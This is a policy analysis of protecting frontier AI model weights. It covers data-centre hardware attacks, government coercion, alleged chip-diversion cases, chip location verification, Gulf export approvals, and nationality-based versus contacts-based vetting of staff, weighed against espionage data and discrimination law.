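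When TEE.fail was published, there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside a laboratory. It also requires physical access to the machine, which a repair technician can have without a login. Guards, cameras and a rule that nobody works on a server alone would reduce the risk in Virginia as much as in Malaysia. This risk fits the weak form of the thesis, provided that "who can copy the weights" includes everyone who can touch the hardware. These safeguards are less reliable when the attacker owns the building, because the owner also employs the guards.

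### Governments with power over a site

No government is publicly known to have taken frontier weights by coercing a data centre's staff or seizing its machines. The documented examples involve other kinds of data.

In March 2016, Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice-president for Latin America, because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not handed over messages that a judge wanted for a drug investigation. WhatsApp said it did not have the messages, and a court released Dzodan the next day. An arrest puts great pressure on an employee, but he can't hand over data that neither he nor his company has. A developer can similarly protect its weights by making sure that no one in the host country can decrypt them.

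A government can also demand that a company move its encryption keys into the country. In February 2018, Apple transferred its Chinese customers' iCloud data to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government to comply with Chinese law. It also began storing the encryption keys for those accounts in China. Until then, Chinese authorities had to go through the American legal system to get the data. Apple could have refused only by withdrawing the service, and an AI developer with customers in such a country could face the same choice.

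Police can physically seize servers, a crude measure that can also affect customers who aren't the target. In May 2006, Swedish police raided a Stockholm hosting company to shut down The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, and also took servers belonging to the company's other customers. The Pirate Bay was running again within days.

A similar raid on an AI data centre would probably fail to capture usable weights if the developer had prepared for it. The copy on disk would be encrypted, and the copy in memory would disappear soon after the power went off. Once the developer saw its machines go offline, it could set its key server to reject further requests from them. The government would still have the chips, and the developer's customers would lose service.

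Secret cooperation between a government and the building's owner is more dangerous. If the government ordered the owner to let its engineers in and leave the machines running, they could take their time attacking the hardware without the developer noticing. RAND's warning about countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil applies most directly here. Withholding passwords from local employees would not prevent such an attack, because the government would still have physical access to the building.

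This risk is the most serious objection to the strong form of the thesis. Suppose a developer keeps one copy of its weights in Virginia and another in a country whose government wants them, with identical access lists and no keys held by local staff. The foreign copy is less safe because that government can create access the developer never approved. The developer can make this harder with key servers outside that country and tamper-resistant hardware, but the hardware's manufacturers don't claim to protect against the kind of attack such a government could carry out.

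A rule on server location would address only part of the problem. The Chinese engineers who helped maintain the Pentagon's cloud could have come under pressure in China even though the servers were in the United States. Servers brought home are also within reach of the home government, which worries European customers of American cloud companies. An American export rule would reasonably focus on foreign governments, but a company choosing a site has to consider every government that could give orders to its staff, landlord or parent company.

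### The strikes on Gulf data centres in March 2026

In early March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones damaged three Amazon data centres. Amazon said they had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Kahn (2026) attributed the attacks to Iranian drones or missiles and reported that they forced the facilities offline, with outages in banking and payments. The strikes also caused structural damage and cut power to equipment (Fortune, 2026), and Amazon expected recovery to be "prolonged".

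The drone strikes are well documented, and access controls could not have prevented them. The reports describe damage and outages, not theft, and destroying a server does not give the attacker a copy of its contents. A developer with another copy elsewhere would still have its model, although it might take months to replace the chips and repair the building.

War damage to data centers shows that some sites are safer than others only if "safe" includes staying in service. Continuous service matters a great deal to a bank or hospital that depends on a model, so the risk of war damage is a good reason to spread computing capacity across regions. It is a weaker reason for export controls on weights, which are meant to keep the weights from people who shouldn't have them.

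Protecting against an outage can make theft easier, because every extra working copy of the weights must also be guarded. Developers can reduce this risk by encrypting spare copies and storing the keys elsewhere. Encryption would also help if a bombing left disks unguarded in the rubble, which is the most plausible way for a bombing to lead to theft.

### Servers that leave after delivery

Diverted servers provide computing power rather than model weights, since new servers normally arrive without a model on them. In one of the most detailed cases, prosecutors allege that people linked to Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips, sold its servers to a buyer in Southeast Asia and then sent them on to China.

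According to Fortune (2026), the defendants allegedly filled the buyer's warehouse with thousands of dummy servers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's own compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, after the real equipment had allegedly gone. One auditor was away, staying with a buyer. In December, just before a Commerce Department inspection, a camera recorded the broker Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

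Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant is at large. Prosecutors have not charged the company.

The alleged scheme defeated a control based on location. Inspectors went to the correct warehouse and counted the expected number of boxes, but the boxes had the wrong contents. North Korean workers had fooled employers in much the same way by using other people's identity documents. In a separate case, Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China.

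Chinese-owned companies in the United States have leased or resold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia, according to a CBS News investigation reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A sale inside the United States is not an export, so the first licensing check might not come until the chips leave the country.

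An AI developer's access list doesn't affect the diversion of servers, because the developer doesn't own them. Diversion matters to weight security mainly because it supplies computing power to someone who has stolen a model another way. However, the thief could also rent the few servers needed, a number well below the threshold in section 744.24.

### What a chip location check would verify

The Chip Security Act, which has not become law, would make it harder to pass off a dummy as a server. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, and in December Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip bills for the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

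The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to the House would require a security mechanism for every advanced data-centre chip exported from the United States or moved within or between foreign countries. The mechanism would have to show whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", which means an arms-embargoed country or another that the commerce secretary names. The secretary could choose among several methods:

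- inspections or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements from an American-headquartered company, or another that the secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- electronic signals that measure the chip's distance from a known point
- any other method that gives similar confidence

An American company making such a statement would have to certify that it keeps continuous, secure control over how the chips are operated, repaired and disposed of. This requirement concerns who controls the chips more than where they are. Otherwise, the act would verify very little about access. A preliminary study would look for ways to detect whether someone had illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the binding requirement covers only diversion. The act also doesn't direct the secretary to require a kill switch, so a chip found in Shenzhen could keep working.

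The electronic check works by timing a chip's reply to a message, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the message, and the chip returns an authenticated reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least about 17 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of distance, because network congestion also causes delay.

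This check might have exposed the dummies that allegedly fooled Super Micro's auditors, because a plastic replica could not respond. But it depends on a secret key stored in the chip. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the key, which would let another device in Malaysia respond in place of a chip in China. They propose identifying each chip by tiny differences in its hardware, and in small tests they correctly re-identified up to 100 percent of chips.

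*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the committee's version of the act calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise ones. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the hair dryer in the Super Micro case illustrates what people can do with advance notice.

In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen recommend combining electronic checks to find suspicious chips with inspections to follow them up. They think this would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs at a feasible price, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would need ten extra staff and $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That excludes what exporters would spend to meet the new licence conditions.

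Foreign governments might also resist. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator called Nvidia to a meeting over claims that its chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

Even a perfect location check would not settle the main access question, which is who uses the chip. Tech Policy Press observes that a GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. The check can show that a chip stayed in the approved country, but the licence needs other terms to govern who uses it there.

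### The Gulf approvals

The American approvals for data centres in the Gulf are meant to supply those terms. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, as The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported. Even if each chip ran at only 40 percent of the older B200's top speed on 16-bit numbers, 35,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold in the abandoned control on weights, in a little over five weeks.

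Both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The public knows little about these requirements. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* recommended publicising them as part of a clear roadmap for exports to the region.

The earlier political agreement with the Emirates shows the intended design more clearly. When the two governments announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centres and offer American-managed cloud services. The governments planned to check customers' identities and reserve the computing power for large American cloud companies and approved providers. The Emirates also promised stronger protection against diversion.

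If the licences follow that design, they combine several kinds of control. Site security and inventories make it harder to tamper with chips or ship them out. American operators can keep passwords and keys away from local staff, and customer checks limit who uses the chips remotely. BIS used a similar mix in its January 2026 conditions for chips going to China. Without the licence terms, outsiders cannot tell how strict the Gulf controls are or whether anyone checks them.

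Pressure from the host government is harder to remove by contract. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the Emirates' national security adviser, and Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, so the owner of each building is closely connected to the government that could order a search of it. Both governments have a strong reason not to interfere, since Washington could cut off their supply of chips. That threat may protect the sites better than any physical security, but it would protect them less if a government decided that a copy of a frontier model was worth more than the next shipment of chips.

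The approvals cover chips, but American companies may also want to run their models on those chips. OpenAI, a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus, would need a copy of a model's weights on site to run the model there. Because the control list has no entry for weights, the hardware licences may be the main export-control protection for any weights in the Gulf, but their public terms do not mention weights.

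## Nationality as a screening test: accuracy, legal limits and effects on researchers

A company has to decide whom to trust with access, wherever its servers are. American export law restricts access mainly by nationality. There is a reasonable case for this, since some governments can threaten or reward their citizens and put pressure on relatives who still live in the country. Citizenship is also quick to check for employees, who can show a passport, although Anthropic could not check it for its customers in June.

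Nationality is only a rough guide to how easily a foreign government could pressure someone. A Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California may be harder to threaten than an American with parents in Shanghai. Some insiders have no foreign connection and just want money or a better job at a rival.

### What espionage records show

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the most direct comparison of spying rates by birthplace. It counts 1,485 identified spies on American soil from 1990 to 2019, 890 of them born abroad. In an average year, the authorities caught about one in 13.1 million native-born Americans and one in 2.2 million foreign-born residents, about six times the native-born rate. For people born in China, the figure was one in 404,000, or about 32 times the native-born rate.

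These differences are large, but they don't measure what an AI company needs to know. Nowrasteh sorted people by birthplace, so his foreign-born group includes naturalised citizens and green-card holders, whom the deemed-export rule exempts. He also defined spying broadly. About two-thirds of the offences against the government were violations of the Arms Export Control Act, and many of the 172 Mexican-born offenders had sold weapons to drug cartels and other criminals.

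The ratio may also be too high if investigators look harder at immigrants. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, a study of espionage prosecutions, describes how the authorities charged two innocent naturalised Americans of Chinese descent, Guoqing Cao and Shuyu Li, with spying for China.

Even if the ratio is right, it is weak evidence about any one person. People with access to valuable secrets are surely more likely to become spies than the general population, but the vast majority of people excluded by a nationality rule would still pose no threat. A rule against people born in China would also miss many of China's agents. Of the 276 people in Nowrasteh's data who spied for China, 62 percent were born there and 24 percent were born in the United States.

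*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) examined 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1947. Of the 67 in the group from 1990 onwards, 60 percent had volunteered, and family or friends recruited 40 percent of the others. Money was a motive for 28 percent of the group and divided loyalties for 22 percent. Because Herbig studied only Americans, her data cannot show whether foreigners are riskier, but they show that a citizens-only rule leaves a good deal of risk in place.

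An earlier Defense Department study, summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, found that American spies since 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised citizens and to have foreign ties, although 65 percent were native-born. The deemed-export rule does not screen citizens for foreign ties.

### Excluding foreigners or shortening the list

Suppose 2,000 employees can copy a company's weights, and 800 of them are foreign. Assume that in a given year one citizen in 10,000 and one foreigner in 1,000 would try to steal the weights. This ten-to-one ratio is more favourable to a nationality rule than Nowrasteh's six to one. The company should expect 0.12 would-be thieves a year among its 1,200 citizens and 0.8 among its 800 foreigners, or 0.92 in total.

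| Who keeps access | People | Expected insiders a year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,000 | 0.92 | None |
| Citizens only | 1,200 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 50 people drawn evenly from both groups | 50 | 0.023 | 97.5% |
| 50 citizens | 50 | 0.005 | 99.5% |

Excluding all foreigners removes 87 percent of the expected insiders and excludes 1,000 people for each insider removed. The benefit depends heavily on how much riskier foreigners are assumed to be than citizens. At a ratio of six to one it falls to 80 percent, and at equal risk it would be 40 percent, which is foreigners' share of the staff. Cutting the list to 50 people by keeping one in 40 from each group removes 97.5 percent whatever the ratio.

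The short list takes access away from more people, 1,950 instead of 800, and from more people per insider. But most of them never needed to copy the weight file and could keep working through a restricted interface. A ban on foreigners using the models at all, like the one Anthropic faced in June, would stop many of them from doing their jobs. A ban that covered only the weight file would disrupt their work much less, but would leave 1,200 citizens able to copy it.

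Nationality still makes some difference once the list is short. Choosing 50 citizens instead of a mixed group would cut the expected number of insiders from 0.023 to 0.005 a year, or about one fewer insider every 56 years. A company that expects a determined attack by a foreign state might think this worthwhile, even if it had to keep some of its best engineers off the list. But the benefit would disappear if foreign intelligence services responded by targeting citizens, making each of the 50 about five times as likely to become an insider.

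### How many researchers a rule would affect

The 40 percent foreign share in the example is an assumption because, according to Just Security, company-level figures are not public. The available data cover AI researchers more generally, and each source defines "foreign" differently.

The 70 percent estimate mentioned earlier comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which counted leading researchers born or educated abroad. CSET's *Voices of Innovation* found that 87 percent of that group still had a US affiliation in September 2022. CSET reported in 2019 that more than half of the overall AI workforce were born abroad, as were about two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related fields.

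MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covers a narrower group: researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. MacroPolo, then the Paulson Institute's think tank, defined a researcher's origin as the country of their undergraduate degree. By that measure, 47 percent of the researchers sampled in 2022 came from China, up from 29 percent in 2019. Researchers of American and Chinese origin together made up 75 percent of the sample at US institutions, up from 58 percent. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025) interprets the tracker as showing that the United States is becoming more dependent on Chinese talent.

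None of these figures measures how many people a nationality rule would exclude, and they probably overstate how many current researchers would lose access. A researcher with a degree from Beijing may since have become an American citizen, and CSET's foreign-educated group can include people born in the United States. The rule would most affect recent graduates and new recruits, who have had less time to get a green card.

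Most top Chinese AI researchers who work in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced the 100 researchers of Chinese origin in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who worked at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models include one that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. If a company protected its secrets with a rule that drove away people like Yang, the rule could help its competitors more than a leak would.

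A sample of 100 established researchers cannot show whether younger ones still want to come to the United States. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of NeurIPS authors at US institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang think more Chinese researchers are choosing to stay at home. However, the figures don't separate the effect of American policy from the attraction of China's AI industry, which was growing quickly.

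### After the China Initiative

The China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage, offers some evidence of how suspicion based on origin affects scientists. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the programme openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen. Many of the cases concerned undisclosed links with Chinese institutions. The authorities arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021, but prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. The department ended the programme in early 2022, citing "perceptions" that the programme unfairly painted people of Chinese origin as disloyal (Physics World, *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*).

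Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Yet 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

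The survey probably overstates the fear. The researchers could not draw respondents at random, and they warn that both likely sources of bias exaggerate the initiative's harm. They ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group set up in response to Chen's case. The pandemic had also brought a rise in anti-Asian hostility, and 83 percent of respondents had experienced insults outside work in the previous year.

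Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the published study, reports that 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent left the United States between 2010 and 2021. Annual departures rose from 900 to 2,621 over that period, and increased by 75 percent after the initiative began. In 2021, about two-thirds of those who left went to China.

But departures were already rising before 2018. If the 75 percent increase compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018, and departures had been growing by nearly 7 percent a year since 2010. At that rate, about 1,800 would have left in 2021 anyway. The other 800 or so could have left because of the initiative, the pandemic, hostility towards Asians or better jobs in China. The researchers identified scientists by Chinese surnames and changes of affiliation on their papers, so the count can include American-born scientists and miss anyone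 who stopped publishing.

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, used a stronger method to study a related crackdown. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began investigating researchers, largely over undisclosed foreign funding. The study compared 35,140 life scientists who had collaborated with researchers in China with 78,086 who had collaborated only with researchers in other foreign countries. After 2018, the number of biomedical papers published by the first group fell by about 2 percent relative to the second, and citations to those papers fell by about 10 percent. The gap began to appear in 2019, before the pandemic.

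Citations are an imperfect measure of lost science, since a paper with Chinese co-authors may attract more Chinese readers. But the comparison suggests the harm went well beyond the few hundred scientists under investigation. Researchers told Jia and colleagues they had become less willing to start projects with people in China.

All these studies concern academics facing the fear of prosecution, whereas a nationality rule at an AI company would threaten people's jobs. Companies could offset some of that threat with high pay and interesting work, which may explain why so many AI researchers stayed through the China Initiative. But companies would find it harder to keep someone whose nationality barred them from the most interesting work.

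### What discrimination law allows

The federal statute *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* (8 U.S.C. 1324b) prohibits employers from discriminating by citizenship status against "protected individuals" when hiring or firing. These are broadly US citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum, and permanent residents who have not put off applying for citizenship. Export law exempts a very similar group from deemed-export licensing.

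An engineer on a temporary work visa is outside that group, so this provision does not stop a company from rejecting her because of her immigration status. But a company that rejected Chinese applicants and accepted French ones on the same visa could face a claim of national-origin discrimination, which the law prohibits separately.

Employers may discriminate by citizenship status when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Export controls do not require it, though some employers have assumed they do. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that neither the EAR nor the ITAR contains any hiring requirements. A company therefore cannot use the deemed-export rule to justify advertising a job to citizens only. It may ask for proof of status only from workers whose jobs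 involve controlled items, and should keep this check separate from Form I-9, which confirms a person's right to work.

In April 2023, the Justice Department announced that General Motors would pay $365,000 in civil penalties to settle a discrimination case over its export checks. Until at least September 2021, the company had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment, although export law treats them as US persons. It had also combined the export checks with its I-9 process, so it demanded unnecessary documents from newly hired non-citizens. The settlement required the company to separate the two processes, retrain staff and accept monitoring.

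A developer that restricted its weight-security team to American citizens would be in a weak legal position. No entry on the control list covers weights, so the developer could not easily claim that export law required the restriction, and a green-card holder or refugee could bring a complaint. Even a new licence requirement for weights would not normally justify refusing to hire these applicants, because they would not need a licence. Section 1324b applies to hiring and firing, so a company takes less legal risk under it by hiring without regard to citizenship and then giving the weights only to staff who need them. Other discrimination laws may still apply if the company uses nationality to decide who gets access.

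State law can also make more detailed vetting difficult. Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act covers background reports that an employer buys from an outside investigator. According to Just Security, the employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorisation and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

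Candidates may reasonably want a copy of the report, since a false one could end their careers. An employer can still check references and ask about foreign ties itself, but is unlikely to find a trained agent that way. Just Security suggests that federal help with vetting could ease the conflict.

### Screening by contacts

The ITAR already contain an alternative to judging people by nationality alone. Section 126.18 lets foreign companies, governments and international organisations that have permission to receive American defence technology share it with employees from other countries without separate approval for each employee. A British manufacturer, for example, could share it with an Indian engineer. Before the State Department adopted the rule in 2011, it required American exporters to identify the nationality and birthplace of every such employee who might see technical data, according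 to Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees*. Many companies objected that this conflicted with their own countries' human rights law.

The eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, the current text of the rule, lets the employee qualify with a security clearance from the host government. Otherwise, the employer must screen her for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries and have her sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such contacts include regular travel, business relationships, a home or a salary in one of those countries, and dealings with its agents. The employer must keep the screening records for five years and show them to the State Department on request.

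*Implementation Considerations* (2011), the department's guidance, includes a sample questionnaire with 17 questions on matters such as past military service and relatives who work for a foreign government. Family ties, travel or a second citizenship do not automatically disqualify anyone. The employer has to consider what a relative does or whom an employee meets on a trip.

One commenter on the 2011 proposal wanted to keep judging people by nationality or birthplace, citing the prosecutions of Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia. The State Department replied in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) that all three were naturalised American citizens, so the proposed rule would not have affected their cases, but that all three would have failed the contacts test. The department was defending its own rule in hindsight, and a spy can lie on a questionnaire. Still, the cases show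 that asking about contacts can reveal a risk in someone whose citizenship raises no concern.

The rule still relies partly on nationality. It is a fallback for organisations whose domestic laws prevent them from using a simpler exemption, which covers employees who are citizens only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. The contacts it lists also include "recent or continuing contact" with nationals of a restricted country, which describes almost any Chinese immigrant who keeps in touch with family in China. A cautious employer could reject everyone with such contacts, which would in effect be screening by nationality.

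The exemption also does not cover foreign employees of American companies in the United States, so an AI developer could adopt the method but would still need any licence the ITAR require. The exemption excludes most short-term contractors too, because the department reasoned that employers screen regular staff more carefully and bear more legal responsibility for them. The Mythos Preview incident, which began with a contractor's credentials, supports that caution.

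No published figures seem to exist on how often contacts screening catches spies or rejects honest people. Suppose it catches 80 percent of insiders and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. Screening all 2,000 employees at the company in the earlier example would then wrongly flag about 100 people and catch 0.74 insiders a year. That is about 136 innocent people for each insider caught, compared with roughly 1,000 under a ban on foreigners.

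Screening only the mixed group of 50 would wrongly flag two or three people, few enough for the company to investigate each case thoroughly. The screened group would have 0.0046 expected insiders a year, slightly fewer than in an unscreened group of 50 citizens. If trained agents lied well enough to halve the detection rate to 40 percent, the screened group would have about 0.014, and the citizens-only group would be safer.

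## Proposals compared with the evidence

Of the six main proposals for protecting frontier weights, two restrict foreigners, two rely on vetting, one makes the weights very hard for anyone to copy, and one limits where companies may keep them. One of the six includes screening people's contacts.

### A ban on foreign staff

Just Security, citing The Information, writes that Trump administration officials floated barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models. Industry pushback kept the idea out of the president's June 2026 executive order. The Commerce Department could still impose a ban one company at a time, by requiring licences through letters like the one it sent Anthropic and then denying the applications.

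A House bill of 13 August would place a similar restriction on government research by prohibiting the national laboratories from admitting certain foreign nationals (AIP bill-tracking page, *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026*, 2026).

The industry's main objection is that it could not build frontier models without foreigners. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told staff that the company had argued this forcefully to the government, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which summarises The Information's reporting. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* warned that applying the June restrictions to every laboratory would make developing frontier models unprofitable and potentially illegal. That warning is plausible for a ban on using the models, but too strong for a ban on reading the weight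 file, because few researchers need to read it.

Senators who want to keep Chinese citizens out of the national laboratories have the best reply. They argue that only a complete ban is reliable because the Energy Department cannot vet so many applicants, especially as China increasingly hides people's ties to the Communist Party. LatestLY's *US Senators Urge Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* reports that a House investigation counted 2,000 Chinese citizens working in the laboratories by 2025.

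This argument is somewhat persuasive when an agency has to vet thousands of people. It is much weaker for weights, because a company can limit copying access to a few dozen people and vet each one properly. People can also evade a ban by hiding their identity or ties. North Korean workers got past existing restrictions by posing as Americans, and a foreign intelligence service that can hide a recruit's party ties can also recruit a citizen. In the earlier example of a company with 2,000 employees, a ban still left 1,200 citizens able to copy the weights.

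### A listed control with deemed-export licences

BIS could put weights back on the control list. It removed the only such entry in November, so it does not seem to be planning this now. But Mayer Brown has described how BIS could use its 0Y521 holding category to control models above published technical thresholds. A similar entry for weights would require a licence to send them abroad. Companies would also need a licence for each foreign employee who read them, unless BIS made an exception, as it did in 2025.

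The burden would fall mainly on Chinese researchers. Just Security notes that existing exceptions let companies release certain controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

Adding model weights to the export control list would be most effective against deliberate transfers. Current rules might allow a developer to sell its best model to a firm abroad, and vetting employees would not prevent a sale that the company approves. A listing would be less effective against theft, because thieves would ignore the licence requirement. Companies would also not need a licence to give citizens such as Chenguang Gong access to the weights.

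BIS would also have to keep the threshold current. If better algorithms kept halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take about an eighth as many in January 2027. An unchanged threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was written to cover.

The obvious objection is that licensing causes delay, and BIS has twice declined to apply deemed-export licensing in full to advanced computing technology. Supporters could reply that a rule covering only people who can read the weight file would require few licences. If 50 people at a company could read the file and 20 were foreigners who needed licences, the company would file 20 applications. Each would still take about two months at the 2025 average, but BIS would not have to process applications for hundreds of researchers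 who only query the model. A published threshold would also give companies more warning than a letter that arrives on a Friday evening.

### Control plans with three tiers of vetting

In July 2026, Just Security proposed that AI companies adopt technology control plans like those of defence contractors and chipmakers, with stricter vetting for employees who have more access.

For most staff, the company would only check their citizenship or immigration status and compare their names with the government's lists of restricted people and organisations.

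Employees would have their substantive contacts with certain countries reviewed if they query unreleased models or test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The review would be modelled on the ITAR rule for foreign companies' employees. These employees' work is sensitive even if they never see the weights, because a model's answer to a test question about weapons could be controlled technology.

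The strictest vetting would apply to the few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. Companies could adapt SEAD-4, the guidelines that federal agencies use to decide who gets a security clearance. These cover factors including foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. The Just Security proposal would add a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting, so the company might notice if an employee ran into debt or formed a new foreign tie after starting the job.

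Suppose the company with 2,000 employees put 1,500 in the lightest tier, 450 in the middle and 50 at the top, and that screening employees' contacts wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest people. If the company screened only the top two tiers, about 25 employees would face further questions, compared with about 100 if it screened everyone.

The known cases show a weakness in the tiers. Neither Linwei Ding nor, if the allegations are true, Abdulrahman Alfozan needed access to weights, so a company might have put both men in the lightest tier. The tiers are a reasonable way to protect the weight file, but a company that also wants to protect its methods would have to count access to sensitive documents and meetings when assigning tiers.

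Just Security's proposal is aimed at foreign employees. Companies would do better to vet citizens in the same jobs too, since money motivated more of the American spies in Herbig's study than divided loyalties did. Vetting everyone in a job the same way would also make a discrimination claim harder to win.

ITAR-controlled information is a harder problem because a company can't always know in advance whether a model's answer will fall under the ITAR, and the State Department has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security expects companies would have to exclude some employees from work designed to elicit weapons information, but argues that they should not have to exclude them from the models altogether.

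Screening employees' contacts could still become screening by nationality, as with the ITAR rule. Just Security's best reply is that access determines who is reviewed, so most foreign staff would never need a review, and for the rest, conduct would count for more than their passport. This is convincing only if reviewers clear people with ordinary family ties. A company could test this by comparing the shares of Chinese, Indian and American employees who fail, although with 50 people in the top tier the numbers would be small.

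### Federal help with vetting

Private employers know little about foreign intelligence services, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) offers them some help. President Trump issued it on 5 June, a week before the letter to Anthropic. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) until 3 October to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI.

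The memorandum lists several kinds of help that partnerships "may include":

- sharing intelligence about threats
- testing systems with mock attacks
- assisting with personnel vetting
- joint security research that companies cannot do alone
- improving the physical and cyber security of data centres

Because vetting is optional, agencies could set up partnerships on time without vetting anyone. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in December that the NSA was working with AI companies against foreign spies (*NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*), so some cooperation has begun.

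Federal vetting could catch people whom employers would miss. An agency might know that an applicant's business partner works for a foreign intelligence service, even though the applicant's references and questionnaire look normal. Federal vetting could also ease the conflict with California's law on background reports. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive counterintelligence information and give the company only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state law for just a few defined AI jobs.

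Agencies may not have enough people to vet AI researchers. Experts warned that AI vetting could misread research partnerships and miss real espionage unless humans made the final decision (Sternstein, 2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*). In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Agencies that cannot vet professors promptly would struggle to vet every researcher at several AI companies, but they might manage the 50 people at each who can copy the weights.

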